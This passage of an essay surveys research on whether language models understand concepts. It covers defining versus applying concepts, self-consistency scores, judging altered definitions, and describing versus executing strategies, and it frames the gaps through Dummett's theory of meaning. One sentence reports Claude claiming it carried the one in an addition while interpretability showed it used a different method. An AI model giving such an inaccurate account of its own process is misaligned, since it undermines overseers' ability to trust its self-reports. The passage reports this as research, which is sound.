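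Some of the tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that was about friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In another task, it had to produce a game with nine outcomes, exactly a specified number of which were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understood the concept could easily make a mistake. The psychological examples included 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and a majority of three psychologists decided whether each post showed a particular bias. A model that disagreed with them about a borderline post might still have the concept.

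*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that the failed poem shows poorly integrated understanding rather than an illusion of understanding. GPT-4o could explain the rule and recognise that it had broken it, but this knowledge had too little control over what it wrote. The paper compares this with a case in which Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and says it carried the one, although analysis of its internal workings shows that it used a different method. Poor integration seems the better description of the poem because GPT-4o got two of the three steps right. That description would be less convincing if a model defined a haiku correctly, wrote a bad one and then approved it, since the definition would be the only sign of understanding.

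### Results from newer models

The seven models are now old, and more recent results are mixed. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score in Wu and Xiao's study shows that a current model can apply a definition reliably, at least when the definition is in the prompt.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models agreed with their own earlier use of 491 concepts. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To allow for guessing, the researchers converted the rate of agreement, C, into

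(C − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the rate expected by chance. The average score was 0.89 when models judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. If chance is 50%, these scores mean about 95% and 84% agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary variation, because repeating a test did not always give the same result.

Some models did much worse when they had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, though both figures have large margins of error. A model might also fail this test by changing the question badly, without losing track of the concept.

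A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model classifies foxes as dogs, it might give a fox as an example of a dog and then classify that example as correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the most consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it, so the link may reflect some other difference between the models.

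Newer models also have trouble judging definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five models definitions from an international standard, along with subtly altered versions. One alteration removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2, caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because official definitions can be vague or badly worded. But a model that rejects good and bad definitions alike shows little understanding of them.

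Other studies have also found that models can describe a task correctly but fail to do it. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which simulated competition between sellers, GPT-4.1-mini usually described the correct strategy in about 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it acted correctly as often as it described the right strategy. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports that models can often explain a new Chinese expression but fail to restore the original form behind it. They sometimes give a paraphrase instead, which is the wrong answer but may still show that they know what the expression means.

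*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found the opposite gap in image-text models, which were better at classifying pictures than at explaining their classifications in formal logic. In this respect they are more like most people, who can recognise a chair much more easily than they can define one.

### Why neither test can replace the other

Doing well at sorting examples doesn't guarantee doing well at defining the concept, or the reverse. Herrnstein's pigeons picked out trees but couldn't define them, while the models in the Potemkin study defined concepts but couldn't reliably pick out examples. So a network that sorts photographs of dogs well may not connect being a dog with being an animal, and a model that defines "dog" well may still count a fox as one.

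This matters even to someone who thinks concepts need language, because Dummett's account of meaning covers both when to use a word and what follows from using it. The pigeons had learned something about when to respond to trees but, as far as anyone could tell, nothing about what follows from being a tree. A model that can explain what a slant rhyme is but can't recognise one has the opposite problem. On Dummett's account, neither ability would be enough by itself for having the concept.

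Researchers could test both abilities in the same model and look for a shared cause. They might find a feature that is active when the model defines a sonnet, suppress it, and check whether the model also gets worse at picking sonnets out of a set of poems. If only the definition got worse, even after they had looked for backup features, the model would probably be using one representation to talk about sonnets and another to recognise them.
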